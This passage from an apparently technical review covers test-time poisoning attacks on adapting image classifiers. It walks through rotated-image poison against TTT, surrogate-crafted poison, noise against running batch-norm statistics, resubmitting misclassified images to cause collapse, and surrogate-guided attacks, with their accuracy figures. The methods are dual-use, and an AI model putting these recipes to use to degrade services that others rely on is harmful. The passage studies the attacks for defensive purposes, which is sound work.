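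TTT depends on a link between its two tasks. Sun and colleagues had proved that, for smooth and convex losses, a small enough step on the rotation task also lowers the classification loss when the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is sufficiently positive. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem is only a guide to how they behave. Perry's idea was to find images for which the inner product is negative.

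The attacker can make poisoned images without optimisation, by taking an image from the training set, rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and submitting it. Suppose the submitted image shows a ship lying on its side. The classifier makes four rotated copies and labels them as if the submitted image were upright. It labels the sideways ship "0 degrees", although in training it learned that such a ship has been rotated. The other three labels are wrong by the same angle. To lower its rotation loss, the network has to unlearn how objects are normally oriented, which changes the trunk that the classification branch also uses.

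Perry argues that the submitted image resembles the training data as far as classification is concerned but contradicts it on rotation, so the two gradients should now conflict. The paper tests the effect on accuracy but doesn't measure the gradients.

Perry trained an 18-layer residual network with group normalisation on CIFAR-10. The two branches shared the first three of its four groups of layers. Before the attack, the network labelled 90.2% of the test images correctly. It then received rotated training images one at a time and took one gradient step for each, with a learning rate of 0.001. Every 50 images, Perry froze the network and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set. A few dozen poisoned images seriously reduced the accuracy, and after 1,000 it was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten labels.

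Online learning can cause forgetting without an attacker, so Perry repeated the procedure with three other kinds of input:

- Images of random pixels had no effect.
- CIFAR-10-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise caused some forgetting, but more slowly and to a smaller extent.
- Adversarial examples made with a single large gradient step had a similarly limited effect.

The adversarial examples raised the classification loss, which TTT doesn't use when it adapts, so strong pixel changes had less effect than a simple rotation. An effective attack on the weights has to target the loss that TTT uses to update them.

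The attacker needs only some of the training images, which are public for CIFAR-10, and the knowledge that the model uses the rotation task. However, Perry's stream contained only poison, and the paper doesn't report what happens when benign images are mixed in or come afterwards. Sun and colleagues' code has an option to skip the update when the network is already confident about an image. In Perry's preliminary tests, this slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

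### Poison made on a surrogate

TePA, the test-time poisoning attack by Cong and colleagues, is also indiscriminate. The attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses but not the network's architecture, and never sees its weights or outputs. The attacker also can't control when the poisoned images arrive relative to other users' images, or check whether the attack is working.

Cong and colleagues trained their targets, residual networks with 18 or 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the surrogates on small ImageNet pictures so that the attacker's training images would not overlap with the target's. The surrogate was an 18-layer residual network for attacks on TTT and a VGG-11, an older and simpler design, for attacks on Tent and RPL. The attacker starts with a clean picture and may change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, which is four times a barely visible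 change.

The recipe depends on what the target learns from:

- For TTT, the attacker looks for a change that makes the surrogate misjudge the picture's rotation at every angle. The search takes 20 steps with the picture at one angle, moves on to the next, and goes through all four angles three times.
- For Tent, the attacker takes 200 steps that raise the entropy of the surrogate's prediction. The same images serve as poison for RPL.
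- For DUA, the attacker adds random Gaussian noise to the picture and needs no surrogate, because DUA has no loss to attack.

The searches for TTT, Tent and RPL randomly resize the picture about half the time, so that the poison relies less on quirks of the surrogate. This matters because the attacker cannot adjust images that fail on the real target.

Cong and colleagues measured the damage on 1,000 evaluation images, either clean or with glass blur, fog or reduced contrast at the highest severity. TTT, Tent and RPL adapted to the evaluation images before classifying them, and the researchers then restored the poisoned model. For Tent and RPL, the BN statistics therefore came from the evaluation images themselves, so the poisoned batches could affect the results only through the altered affine parameters. The experiments thus isolate the damage carried by the weights.

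The table puts the main results next to Perry's. The TTT, Tent and RPL figures from Cong and colleagues are for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the DUA figure is for a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Target | What carries the damage | Poisoned images | Gradient steps | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT (Perry) | Shared trunk | 1,000 | 1,000 | Clean images: 90.2% to about 10% |
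| TTT (Cong and colleagues) | Shared trunk | 100 | 100 | Glass blur: down 36.9 points |
| DUA (Cong and colleagues) | Running BN statistics | 10 | None | Clean images: 76.20% to 41.83% |
| Tent (Cong and colleagues) | Affine parameters | 8,000 | 40 | Fog: down 12.5 points; contrast: down 15.2 |
| RPL (Cong and colleagues) | Affine parameters | 8,000 | 40 | Fog: down 7.7 points; contrast: down 10.1 |

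TTT's accuracy on glass-blurred images was 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100, compared with 61.90% for the same network without adaptation. Another 300 poisoned images lowered TTT's accuracy by only about two more points.

Tent and RPL lost much less accuracy than TTT, even though they received 80 times as many poisoned images as TTT did in the 100-image test. Comparing them by number of images exaggerates the gap, because Tent and RPL take one step per batch of 200 images while TTT takes one per image. But Tent still lost less than half as much accuracy after 40 steps as TTT did after 50. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the number of weights each method updates, since TTT updates its whole feature extractor and Tent only its BN layers. The target models also differed in their losses and normalisation, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

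Even after poisoning, Tent and RPL could be more accurate than no adaptation. On low-contrast images, 40 poisoned batches reduced the accuracy of a 50-layer network using RPL from 81.30% to 68.73%, but without adaptation the network labelled only 24.90% correctly. Most of the benefit there evidently came from recomputing the BN statistics, and poison in earlier batches can't remove that benefit.

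### Ten noisy images

Cong and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell from 76.20% to 41.83% after ten poisoned images. They attribute the fall to TTT in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the target was DUA. The starting accuracy also shows that the network was the 50-layer one trained on CIFAR-100, since the version built for TTT began at 65.20%. The paper's best-known result therefore comes from Gaussian noise in the running BN statistics, and involves no surrogate, search or change to any learned weight.

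DUA's update rule explains why ten images are enough. Cong and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.94 and a floor of 0.005. With those settings the first image receives a weight of about 0.10 and the tenth about 0.06. The share of the original training statistics that remains after ten images is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{10}(1-w_k)\approx 0.45$$

More than half of each running mean and variance then comes from the noisy images. Because early images count most, a model is easiest to poison just after it starts.

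Perry's results show that noise is an ineffective way to attack learned weights. Noisy images harmed the group-normalised TTT network only slowly, and rotation was far more effective. An attacker can damage DUA just by making images with unusual statistics, but has to mislead the rotation task to damage TTT.

### Mixing with benign images, and recovery

Real traffic would mix poisoned images with benign ones. Cong and colleagues simulated this by poisoning each image in the stream with a fixed probability. In a stream of 100 images, TTT's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 93.43% with no poison to 88.50% when about half of the images were poisoned and 86.60% when about 80% were. The same kind of network lost more than 30 points on glass-blurred pictures in the unmixed test, so its predictions on clean pictures, which it classifies by a wider margin, seem much harder to change.

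The Tent experiment used 40 batches in which about a fifth of the images were poisoned. Compared with using benign images alone, accuracy was 2.9 points lower on clean pictures, 6.6 on glass blur, 4.9 on fog and 11.6 on low contrast. The attacker still had to supply around 1,600 images.

Benign images can also differ from the ones a user later submits. When Cong and colleagues adapted the classifiers to one corruption and evaluated them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Poison always lowered accuracy, and by more than any mismatched benign images did.

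Adapting to benign images first gave TTT some protection. A hundred poisoned images lowered its accuracy by 22.6 points after it had adapted to 5,000 benign, glass-blurred images, compared with 36.9 points when it had seen no benign images. The benign images had raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, a gain that a small fraction of the poisoned images could undo.

Benign images that arrive after an attack can repair the damage. Cong and colleagues give the clearest figures for DUA on glass blur, where the frozen network's accuracy was 58.10%:

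| Order of images | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 poisoned, then 100 benign | 64.47% |
| 50 poisoned, then 500 benign | 66.60% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 benign | 66.17% |
| 500 benign, then 500 poisoned | 44.43% |

Ten times as much poison made almost no difference once 500 benign images had followed. This follows from the update rule. Once the step size has settled at its floor of 0.005, 500 further images replace about 92% of the running statistics, whatever those contained. For the same reason, 500 poisoned images at the end overwrote most of what the benign ones had contributed.

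Poison in the weights does not fade automatically in this way. Benign images can repair the weights only if their gradients happen to push them back, and with Tent or RPL those gradients depend on predictions that the attack may already have made worse. Cong and colleagues nevertheless report similar recovery for all four methods and call it inevitable for their attack. They leave a lasting version to future work, but note that a temporary fall in accuracy is enough to cause an accident. Collapse would last longer, and later attackers caused it even by reusing ordinary images.

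### What is left without batch normalisation?

Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so poisoned images can't corrupt the statistics used for other images. But poison can still reach the weights. The two attacks on TTT both used group-normalised networks, and in Perry's test, corrupting the weights alone reduced a good classifier to guessing.

DIA's main results leave the same question open for methods that minimise entropy, because every network tested had BN layers. Wu and colleagues note that without BN layers, the attacker has to include the weight update in the search, which their usual shortcut leaves out.

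Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how far damage to the weights accumulates. They compared a one-off attack, which poisons a single batch after a run of benign ones, with a repeated attack, which poisons every batch. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 poisoned images in 200, their indiscriminate attack raised Tent's error on benign images to 28.1% when used once and to 35.7% when repeated. The 7.6-point difference is not necessarily accumulated damage to the weights.

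But TeBN's error also went up, from 31.0% to 35.3%. TeBN carries nothing from one batch to the next, so some other difference between the two experiments must explain those 4.3 points, and it probably affected Tent too. If so, changes to the weights account for roughly three points of Tent's increase. In the targeted version, repetition raised the success rate against Tent by 1.8 points and against TeBN by 0.1. These small effects underestimate what an attacker could do, since Park and colleagues didn't design the poison to change the weights.

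They also attacked SAR, but on a network with BN layers, so the result doesn't show how SAR would perform with the group or layer normalisation its designers intended. Its error rose from 27.6% under the one-off attack to 31.3% under the repeated indiscriminate attack. That increase is smaller than TeBN's and gives no sign of accumulated damage.

Later summaries tend to blur the two routes. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a paper on poisoning models that adapt separately for many users, describes DIA as able to hijack both BN-based and entropy-based methods. DIA did succeed against entropy-based methods, but on networks where those methods also recomputed the BN statistics. *FedPoisonTTP* also credits TePA with transferring across adaptation methods. But Cong and colleagues designed different poison for TTT, DUA and Tent, and reused only the Tent images against another method, RPL. They mainly demonstrated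 transfer from a surrogate to a target with a different architecture and training set.

This leaves a gap for vision transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. The results on TTT suggest that they could be vulnerable through their weights, but those attacks changed most of a residual network by exploiting its rotation task. SAR would update only a transformer's affine parameters and would skip the most uncertain images. Tent's loss of 12 to 15 points after 40 fully poisoned batches is probably a better guide, although it also comes from a different kind of network, and the poison was designed to maximise entropy, where the gradient vanishes.

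## Can a classifier be spoiled with unaltered images?

The attackers described so far all had to alter their images by optimising the pixels, rotating the picture or adding noise. In December 2024, Hoang and colleagues published Reusing of Incorrect Predictions (RIP), an attack that uses unaltered images. The attacker picks one class, such as deer, sends the service pictures of deer and collects the ones it labels wrongly. The attacker then sends those pictures again, adds any new mistakes to the collection, and repeats. Each time, the classifier trains on its own wrong answer as a pseudo-label. It becomes more confident in that answer and starts to make the same mistake on similar pictures.

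The aim is collapse. Write $Y_t$ for the true label of an image that arrives at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ for the predicted label. A model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a non-empty set $S$ of classes for which

$$\Pr\{Y_t\in S\}>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr\{\hat Y_t\in S\}=0$$

A collapsed model no longer predicts some classes, even though images of them keep arriving. This definition comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. Other papers, including *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, call a model collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. This drop is easier to measure, but it can happen while the model still predicts every class.

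### A model with two classes and one dimension

Hoang and colleagues explain the attack with a classifier that sorts single numbers instead of images. Class A has a normal distribution centred on −1 and class B has one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each new point to the class whose curve is higher there. At the start, the boundary lies at 0.5, halfway between the means, and 6.7% of each class falls on the wrong side.

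Suppose the attacker's victim is class B. One round of the attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker submits only those B points that the classifier labels A. At first these all lie below 0.5, and they average about 0.06.
2. The classifier makes randomly altered copies (augmentation), as many adaptation methods do with images. Here it adds Gaussian noise at a level of 0.2.
3. The classifier treats the copies as members of A and updates A's mean to $(1-\kappa)m+\kappa\bar x$, where $m$ is the old mean, $\bar x$ is the mean of the new points and $\kappa$ is the share of the new estimate that enters the average. It updates the variance in the same way.
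4. The boundary moves towards B. Some B points that used to get the right label now get the wrong one, so the attacker has more mistakes to choose from.

The classifier receives no points that it labels B, so B's curve doesn't move. If the variances stayed fixed, moving A's mean from −1 to 0 would put the boundary at 1.0, and 15.9% of class B would fall on the wrong side.

The simulation used 1,000 points and 120 steps. When Hoang and colleagues combined the biased selection with augmentation, the classifier ended up giving nearly every point the same label. It did not collapse this way when they used augmentation with ordinary random sampling. When they used biased selection without augmentation, the boundary moved, but the classifier kept using both labels.

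Hoang and colleagues' explanation is that augmentation spreads each mistake over a wider area, which the wrong class then takes over. In this model, the noise averages to zero, so it hardly affects A's mean and must act mainly through the variance. The attacker's points come from a narrow strip beside the boundary, so a curve fitted to them alone would become narrow too. Noise widens the curve, so it reaches further into B. However, the finding that collapse needs both conditions comes from a simulation with particular settings, and Hoang and colleagues don't prove it in general.

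Slower averaging (a smaller $\kappa$) reduced the damage within the 120 steps. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* shows why this only delays the damage. If an averaged model keeps a share $\beta$ of its old weights at each step, the original weights make up $\beta^n$ of it after $n$ steps. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.999$, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest comes from weights learned from the model's own pseudo-labels, and the averaged model produces the next pseudo-labels.

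### Seven adaptation methods under attack

Hoang and colleagues tested the attack on CoTTA, EATA, ROID and four other methods. RMT, like CoTTA, learns from a slowly averaged copy of itself, called the teacher. RoTTA adds a small memory of recent images, balanced across the predicted classes. TRIBE balances its normalisation across classes and ties its training to the original model. PeTTA, the group's method from the earlier paper, measures how far its internal features have drifted from their original values and adapts more cautiously as the drift grows.

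Hoang and colleagues ran ten trials per dataset with different victim classes, and each attack lasted 500 rounds with batches of 64 images. The attacker did not alter the images, but they already carried the benchmark's impulse noise at the highest severity, which represents an ordinary distribution shift. Every 25 steps, Hoang and colleagues measured the error for each class and averaged it over all classes. The table gives the mean of these averages over the whole run, without and with the attack.

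| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% → 47.0% | 36.3% → 46.2% | 74.4% → 81.7% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% → 58.7% | 37.5% → 53.5% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
| ROID | 28.4% → 37.2% | 28.9% → 47.3% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% → 55.0% | 36.1% → 56.9% | 77.4% → 79.8% |
| RMT | 28.7% → 35.0% | 33.7% → 41.6% | 71.8% → 75.0% |
| EATA | 29.5% → 34.9% | 29.3% → 42.5% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
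| CoTTA | 31.1% → 34.2% | 42.6% → 43.8% | 75.2% → 75.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, every method remained more accurate under attack than the unadapted network. On CIFAR-100-C, all seven were less accurate than the unadapted network, although CoTTA was already worse without an attack. These averages understate the damage at the end of the attack in cases where the error rose throughout.

The harm also spread well beyond the victim class. ROID's average class error rose by 18 percentage points, whereas getting every image of one class out of 100 wrong would raise it by at most one point if nothing else changed. But an average error can't show whether the probability of predicting any class fell to zero, so the table is evidence of serious damage, not of collapse as formally defined. Hoang and colleagues also plotted the labels that a simplified baseline method gave to the victim class's images on CIFAR-10-C.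 The method increasingly labeled those images as the class it had most often mistaken them for at the start.

The attack increased errors much less on ImageNet-C, where error rates were already high and had less room to grow. ImageNet-C also has only 50 images per class for each corruption and severity, too few to fill a single-class batch of 64 without repeats.

### Why CoTTA and EATA held up better

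CoTTA and EATA, the two oldest methods, resisted the attack best overall. Hoang and colleagues attribute CoTTA's resistance to taking its pseudo-labels from the teacher rather than from the model that has just changed, and EATA's to training without randomly augmented images. Tests on the baseline method support both explanations. Stronger augmentation made the attack more damaging, and losses that use augmented images were more vulnerable than plain entropy. Pseudo-labels from the teacher and slower averaging each reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

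Hoang and colleagues conclude that RIP can succeed only against methods that use random augmentation, but their own table shows that it raised the error of EATA, which doesn't use random augmentation, by 13 points on CIFAR-100-C. In the two-class model, biased selection moved the boundary even without augmentation. A similar shift across many classes may explain EATA's result.

The attack also differs from normal use by concentrating on one class, whereas an ordinary batch contains a mixture. A run of images from one class can harm an adapting model even if the model labels them correctly. The tests on real images compare RIP with no attack, but not with an attacker who submits images of the victim class regardless of how the model labels them, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from reusing mistakes.

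### What the attacker still needs

RIP is a black-box attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, not its confidence scores. The attacker must also have labelled pictures of one class, or check the predictions by hand, and the model must misclassify some of the pictures. On the baseline method, pictures with snow, JPEG compression, motion blur or altered contrast worked about as well as those with impulse noise. Batches of 8 to 256 images all raised the error, and the harm grew with batch size up to about 64.

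The attack's main drawback is how much access it requires. With 500 batches of 64 images, the attacker makes 32,000 submissions, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has to occupy the stream for a long time.

### Collapse without an attacker

Hoang and colleagues had already found in their 2023 paper that models can collapse through ordinary use. A surveillance camera, for example, records under the same lighting conditions day after day, while most tests of adaptation showed each condition only once. A 2024 workshop paper by Hoang, Vo and Do, *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, presents this kind of recurrence and RIP as two ways an adapting model can degrade.

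The earlier paper uses the same two-class classifier, without augmentation or an attacker who selects mistakes. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true shares of the two classes, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of A predictions that are really B. If all the errors go in this direction, the share of points labelled A is

$$\hat p_{A,t}=\frac{p_A}{1-\varepsilon_t}$$

which reaches 1 when $\varepsilon_t=p_B$. Now let $D$ be the distance between the true means and $d_t$ the expected distance from A's estimated mean to B's true mean. Hoang and colleagues prove that

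$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le \kappa\,p_A\left(D-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\varepsilon_t}\right)$$

A's mean therefore moves towards B whenever $\varepsilon_t>1-d_{t-1}/D$. At the start $d_0=D$, so any error of this kind moves it. Once the mean has moved a fifth of the way to B, it moves further only if more than 20% of A predictions are wrong. With a constant error share, the mean would shift part of the way and stop, so collapse requires the share to keep rising. A RIP attacker raises it by collecting new mistakes as the boundary moves. The moving boundary can also produce enough new errors without an attacker. In a simulation, randomly flipping 10% of the correct B labels at each step caused collapse.

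Hoang and colleagues tested real networks on the same 15 image corruptions 20 times over, with images arriving in stretches dominated by a few classes. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error was 24.6% on the first pass. By the seventh pass it had exceeded the unadapted network's 43.5%, and by the twentieth it was 70.3%. At that point RoTTA labelled almost every animal a deer and vehicles generally as airplanes. Classes that the original network represented similarly were the most likely to merge. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA, EATA and TRIBE all reached error rates of at least 99%.

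Here, CoTTA and EATA, the methods that best withstood RIP, had errors above 80% on CIFAR-10-C from the first pass, probably because they were not designed for runs of similar classes. PeTTA's error stayed between 22% and 25% throughout, but it rose by 13 points under RIP. A method's stability over a long stream is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attacker who selects its mistakes.

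Collapse can also happen when the classes are balanced. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran ETA on a long stream of slowly changing corruptions in which all 1,000 ImageNet classes were equally common. They tracked ten randomly chosen classes, and ETA eventually stopped predicting any of them.

### Why malice is hard to recognise

Lim and colleagues point out that when a classifier predicts fewer and fewer classes, it is impossible to know without true labels whether the model has collapsed or the incoming images really belong to only a few classes.

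In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) found that repeating a stream with few classes could improve or harm EATA, depending on the learning rate. The stream contained only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was shown five times. At a low learning rate, the error fell from 51.2% on the first pass to 44.2% on the fifth, as the model specialised in the classes present. At six times that rate, the error rose from 70.7% to 76.9%, and one of the two runs collapsed. They had switched off EATA's penalty on parameter changes, so the standard version might have done better.

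EATA's error at the higher rate rose from 58.1% to 78.6% when the 50 classes dominated the stream but the other 950 still appeared. An operator could see similar damage after an attack, a long run of similar pictures, or a choice of too high a learning rate.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* argues that attacks on a whole class are easy to detect because they make one label unusually common. That label's frequency would alert an operator to a problem but wouldn't identify its cause. A detector trained to find adversarial changes to pixels would be little help, because RIP's images contain none.

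The attacker's behaviour can also look innocent. Hoang and colleagues note that ordinary users might trigger the same effect by accident. Someone who gets a wrong answer may well submit the photograph again, and someone with many pictures that the model handles badly may upload them all. An operator could block exact duplicates, but this would also stop the user who tries again. It might not stop a determined attacker, because in the two-class model, the submitted points need only be misclassified and can differ each time.

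## How much damage remains under realistic limits on the attacker?

RIP requires a very long run of submissions but almost no knowledge of the classifier. DIA works with only a few images if the attacker has a great deal of access. Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave the attacker less access than DIA assumes. Su and colleagues withheld the current weights, the view of other users' images and the head start that Cong and colleagues had allowed, and concluded that earlier work may have exaggerated the danger. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) withheld only the true labels and concluded that adapting classifiers remain easy to harm.

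### An attacker who cannot see the other users

Su and colleagues propose a protocol that assumes a grey-box attacker, who must send poison during normal operation. Every submission counts towards a budget, because a flood of queries from one user could raise an alarm.

In the experiments, the poisoned images arrive in separate batches between the benign ones. If a method recomputes its BN statistics for each batch, the poisoned images can't affect benign predictions through those statistics, so the results measure damage through the weights. TeBN, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, would be immune.

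Because the attacker can't read the current weights, Su and colleagues use a surrogate model that starts from the initial weights and tracks the service as it changes. After each poisoned batch $A$, the service returns its predicted probabilities $p_\theta(x)$. The attacker then takes ten gradient steps to bring the surrogate's probabilities $p_{\hat\theta}(x)$ closer to them, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

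Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when the predictions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they diverge. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Computing the KL term requires a probability for every label, so the attack as designed wouldn't work on a service that returns only the most likely label.

The attacker designs the next poisoned batch on the surrogate, using 40 steps of gradient search without querying the service. The table shows how much the surrogate helps by comparing the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images under one of the attacks described below, for each model used to craft the poison.

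| Poison crafted on | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, never updated | 38.1% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| Distilled surrogate | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| The service's actual current model | 56.8% | 52.3% | 27.4% |

Hiding the current weights therefore gives little protection if the service returns full probabilities. Hiding them made the most difference for EATA, where using the surrogate weakened the attack by seven points.

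### Poison that looks normal inside the network

DIA optimises the poison against the benign images in the batch. An attacker who can't see those images could substitute some of their own. But as Su and colleagues point out, the search would then find the easy solution of distorting the normalisation that the poison and the substitutes share, which has little effect on real benign images that arrive in a different batch. The substitutes would also use up half of the attacker's submissions, even though they contain no poison.

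Their solution is to optimise the poisoned images by themselves and require them to resemble ordinary images inside the network. At each of $L$ layers, the attacker measures the mean $\mu^l$ and covariance $\Sigma^l$ of an image's features over all positions, once for the clean picture and once for its poisoned version (marked with a tilde). The attacker then solves

$$\min_{A}\max_{\lambda}\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}L_{\text{attack}}(x)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\big)$$

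The weights $\lambda_l$ start at zero and grow as long as the two sets of features differ, so a layer with a large mismatch receives a growing penalty.

Su and colleagues justify this with a result from learning theory. If poisoned and benign images have the same feature distribution, the average loss on one group should be close to the average loss on the other. This doesn't work as a proof, because the poisoned images already have a high loss before the classifier adapts and the benign images don't, so matching these features can't be enough to equalise the losses. Their appendix gives a less formal but more convincing explanation. The classifier trains on wrong predictions for images whose early features look ordinary, and then makes the same mistakes on benign images with similar features.

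In the experiments, the constraint made poisoning more damaging when the attacker had an up-to-date surrogate. Confident wrong poison raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to only 20.2% without the constraint, but to 54.1% with it. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on fixed classifiers, raised the error to only 26.3%, so fooling the classifier on the poisoned images is evidently not enough to cause many errors on other people's images. But when the attacker used the initial model instead of the surrogate, adding the constraint to the high-entropy attack reduced Tent's error from 63.0% to 37.3%.

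### Two kinds of wrong answer

The attack loss in the formula above comes in two versions, because adaptation methods differ in which images they learn from.

The Notch High Entropy (NHE) attack is for methods that learn from every image. It pushes the prediction towards a target $Q$ that gives the true label no probability and divides it equally among the other $K-1$ labels:

$$L_{\text{NHE}}(x)=-\sum_{k}Q_k\log p_k(x),\qquad Q_k=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k \text{ is the true label}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

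Cong and colleagues maximised entropy without this gap, so the true label could still score slightly higher than the others, and Tent's update would then have helped. With NHE, the highest-scoring label should be a wrong one.

Su and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the large gradients that high-entropy images produce. But the gradient of the entropy with respect to label $k$'s logit, $-p_k(\log p_k+H)$, is zero at the NHE target, where every wrong label has $\log p_k=-H$ and the true label has $p_k=0$. The damage to Tent must therefore come from images that don't fully reach the target. Suppose there are ten labels, and the model gives the true one a probability of 2%, one wrong label 18% and the other eight 10% each. The gradient is then 0.034 for the true label's logit and −0.093 for the leading wrong label's, so a step that lowers the entropy raises the wrong label's logit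 and lowers the true label's further.

EATA and other methods that skip uncertain images would ignore much of this poison, so Su and colleagues also designed the Balanced Low Entropy (BLE) attack, which tries to make the model confidently wrong. BLE assigns a different wrong label to each class. The simplest approach, raising the loss on the true label as far as possible, tends to push every image towards the same wrong label, and EATA and ROID give less weight to images whose predictions are all alike. To pair classes with wrong labels, the attacker keeps a running record of which classes the model confuses and chooses the pairs with the highest total confusion, using each wrong label only once. The attacker then alters each poisoned image to push the model's prediction towards the label paired with the image's own class.

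Both attacks require the true labels of the poisoned images, which the attacker can easily supply for their own pictures.

### Compared with not adapting

Su and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity, without a reset, and poisoned half of the images in the stream. They tested six methods described in earlier sections, plus TTAC. TTAC trains the whole feature extractor to keep its features close to the distribution it produced on the training data. The table gives the error on benign images without an attack and under whichever of NHE and BLE did more damage. The bottom row shows the same network without adaptation.

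| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| RPL | 21.0% → 72.4% | 47.1% → 91.7% | not tested |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | not tested |
| TTAC | 17.4% → 34.0% | 31.9% → 34.6% | not tested |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.1% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 66.4% |
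| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 57.7% |
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, poisoning made Tent and RPL perform far worse than a model that doesn't adapt, and made EATA perform slightly worse than one. SAR kept about two thirds of its benefit from adapting, and CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of theirs. According to Su and colleagues, CoTTA and ROID resist poisoning because averaging stops their weights from changing quickly.

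All four methods tested on ImageNet-C still did better under attack than no adaptation. Tent's error rose to 78.0%, which removed most of its original benefit of nearly 19 points but left it four points below the frozen network's 82.1%. For CoTTA and ROID, maximising the loss on the true label did more damage than NHE or BLE, but it raised their errors only to 68.8% and 59.9%, still well below 82.1%.

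On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error was 60.3% even without an attack, 14 points higher than the frozen network's. Wang, Fink and colleagues found much the same in their tests. The attack therefore accounts for only part of Tent's 92.1% error. RPL without an attack was also slightly worse than no adaptation.

One attack that Su and colleagues tested made Tent and RPL more accurate. It came from research on poisoned training data, and it changes each image so that the model takes it for the next label in the list. On CIFAR-100-C, it reduced Tent's error from 60.3% to 33.9% and RPL's from 47.1% to 34.3%. Su and colleagues don't explain the improvement. One possibility is that confident predictions produce small entropy gradients, so the poisoned half of the stream barely changed Tent's weights. Another is that the shifted labels were spread evenly over the classes and so counteracted a drift towards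 predicting only a few of them. Either way, the improvement shows that both methods were already failing without the poison.

Poison in separate batches can't harm TeBN, which had an average error of 35.4% on CIFAR-100-C in tests by Wang, Fink and colleagues. Tent, RPL, EATA and SAR all had higher error under attack. The figures come from two different papers but should be roughly comparable, because the frozen networks in both had almost the same error. An operator who expected poison in separate batches would have done better to skip the weight updates, which improved EATA's accuracy by only about three points when nobody attacked.

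### Half the traffic and a third of the pixel range

The protocol restricts what the attacker knows, but it lets the attacker supply half of all the images and change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. That is about 77/255, more than twice the limit that Cong and colleagues set. Su and colleagues note that heavy corruption makes the changes harder to notice, but they report no results for a smaller limit. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* cites Su and colleagues for its limit of 16/255, but their appendix gives a different value.

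They did test smaller shares of the stream on CIFAR-10-C, using NHE against Tent and BLE against EATA and SAR:

| Poisoned share of the stream | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% → 39.2% | 18.0% → 22.2% | 19.0% → 19.9% |
| 20% | 20.4% → 62.2% | 17.8% → 28.3% | 18.9% → 21.3% |
| 50% | 19.7% → 73.9% | 18.0% → 45.2% | 18.9% → 26.8% |

Su and colleagues conclude that the attacks work at every budget, but when the attacker sent a tenth of the traffic, all three methods still had a lower error than the frozen network's, which was about 44%. Only Tent lost most of the benefit of adapting. A tenth of a busy public service's traffic is a great deal for one person to send.

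Sending the poison in a short burst did somewhat more damage than spreading the same amount evenly. EATA's error was 51.0% with the burst and 45.2% with even spacing, and CoTTA's worst results were 20.9% and 18.3%. Limiting how many images one account can submit per hour would therefore reduce the damage somewhat, even if the total amount of poison stayed the same.

### Taking away only the labels

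Rifat and colleagues start from a different weakness in earlier work, which is that indiscriminate DIA relies on the true labels of other people's images. When they replaced those labels with the classifier's own predictions, DIA almost stopped working.

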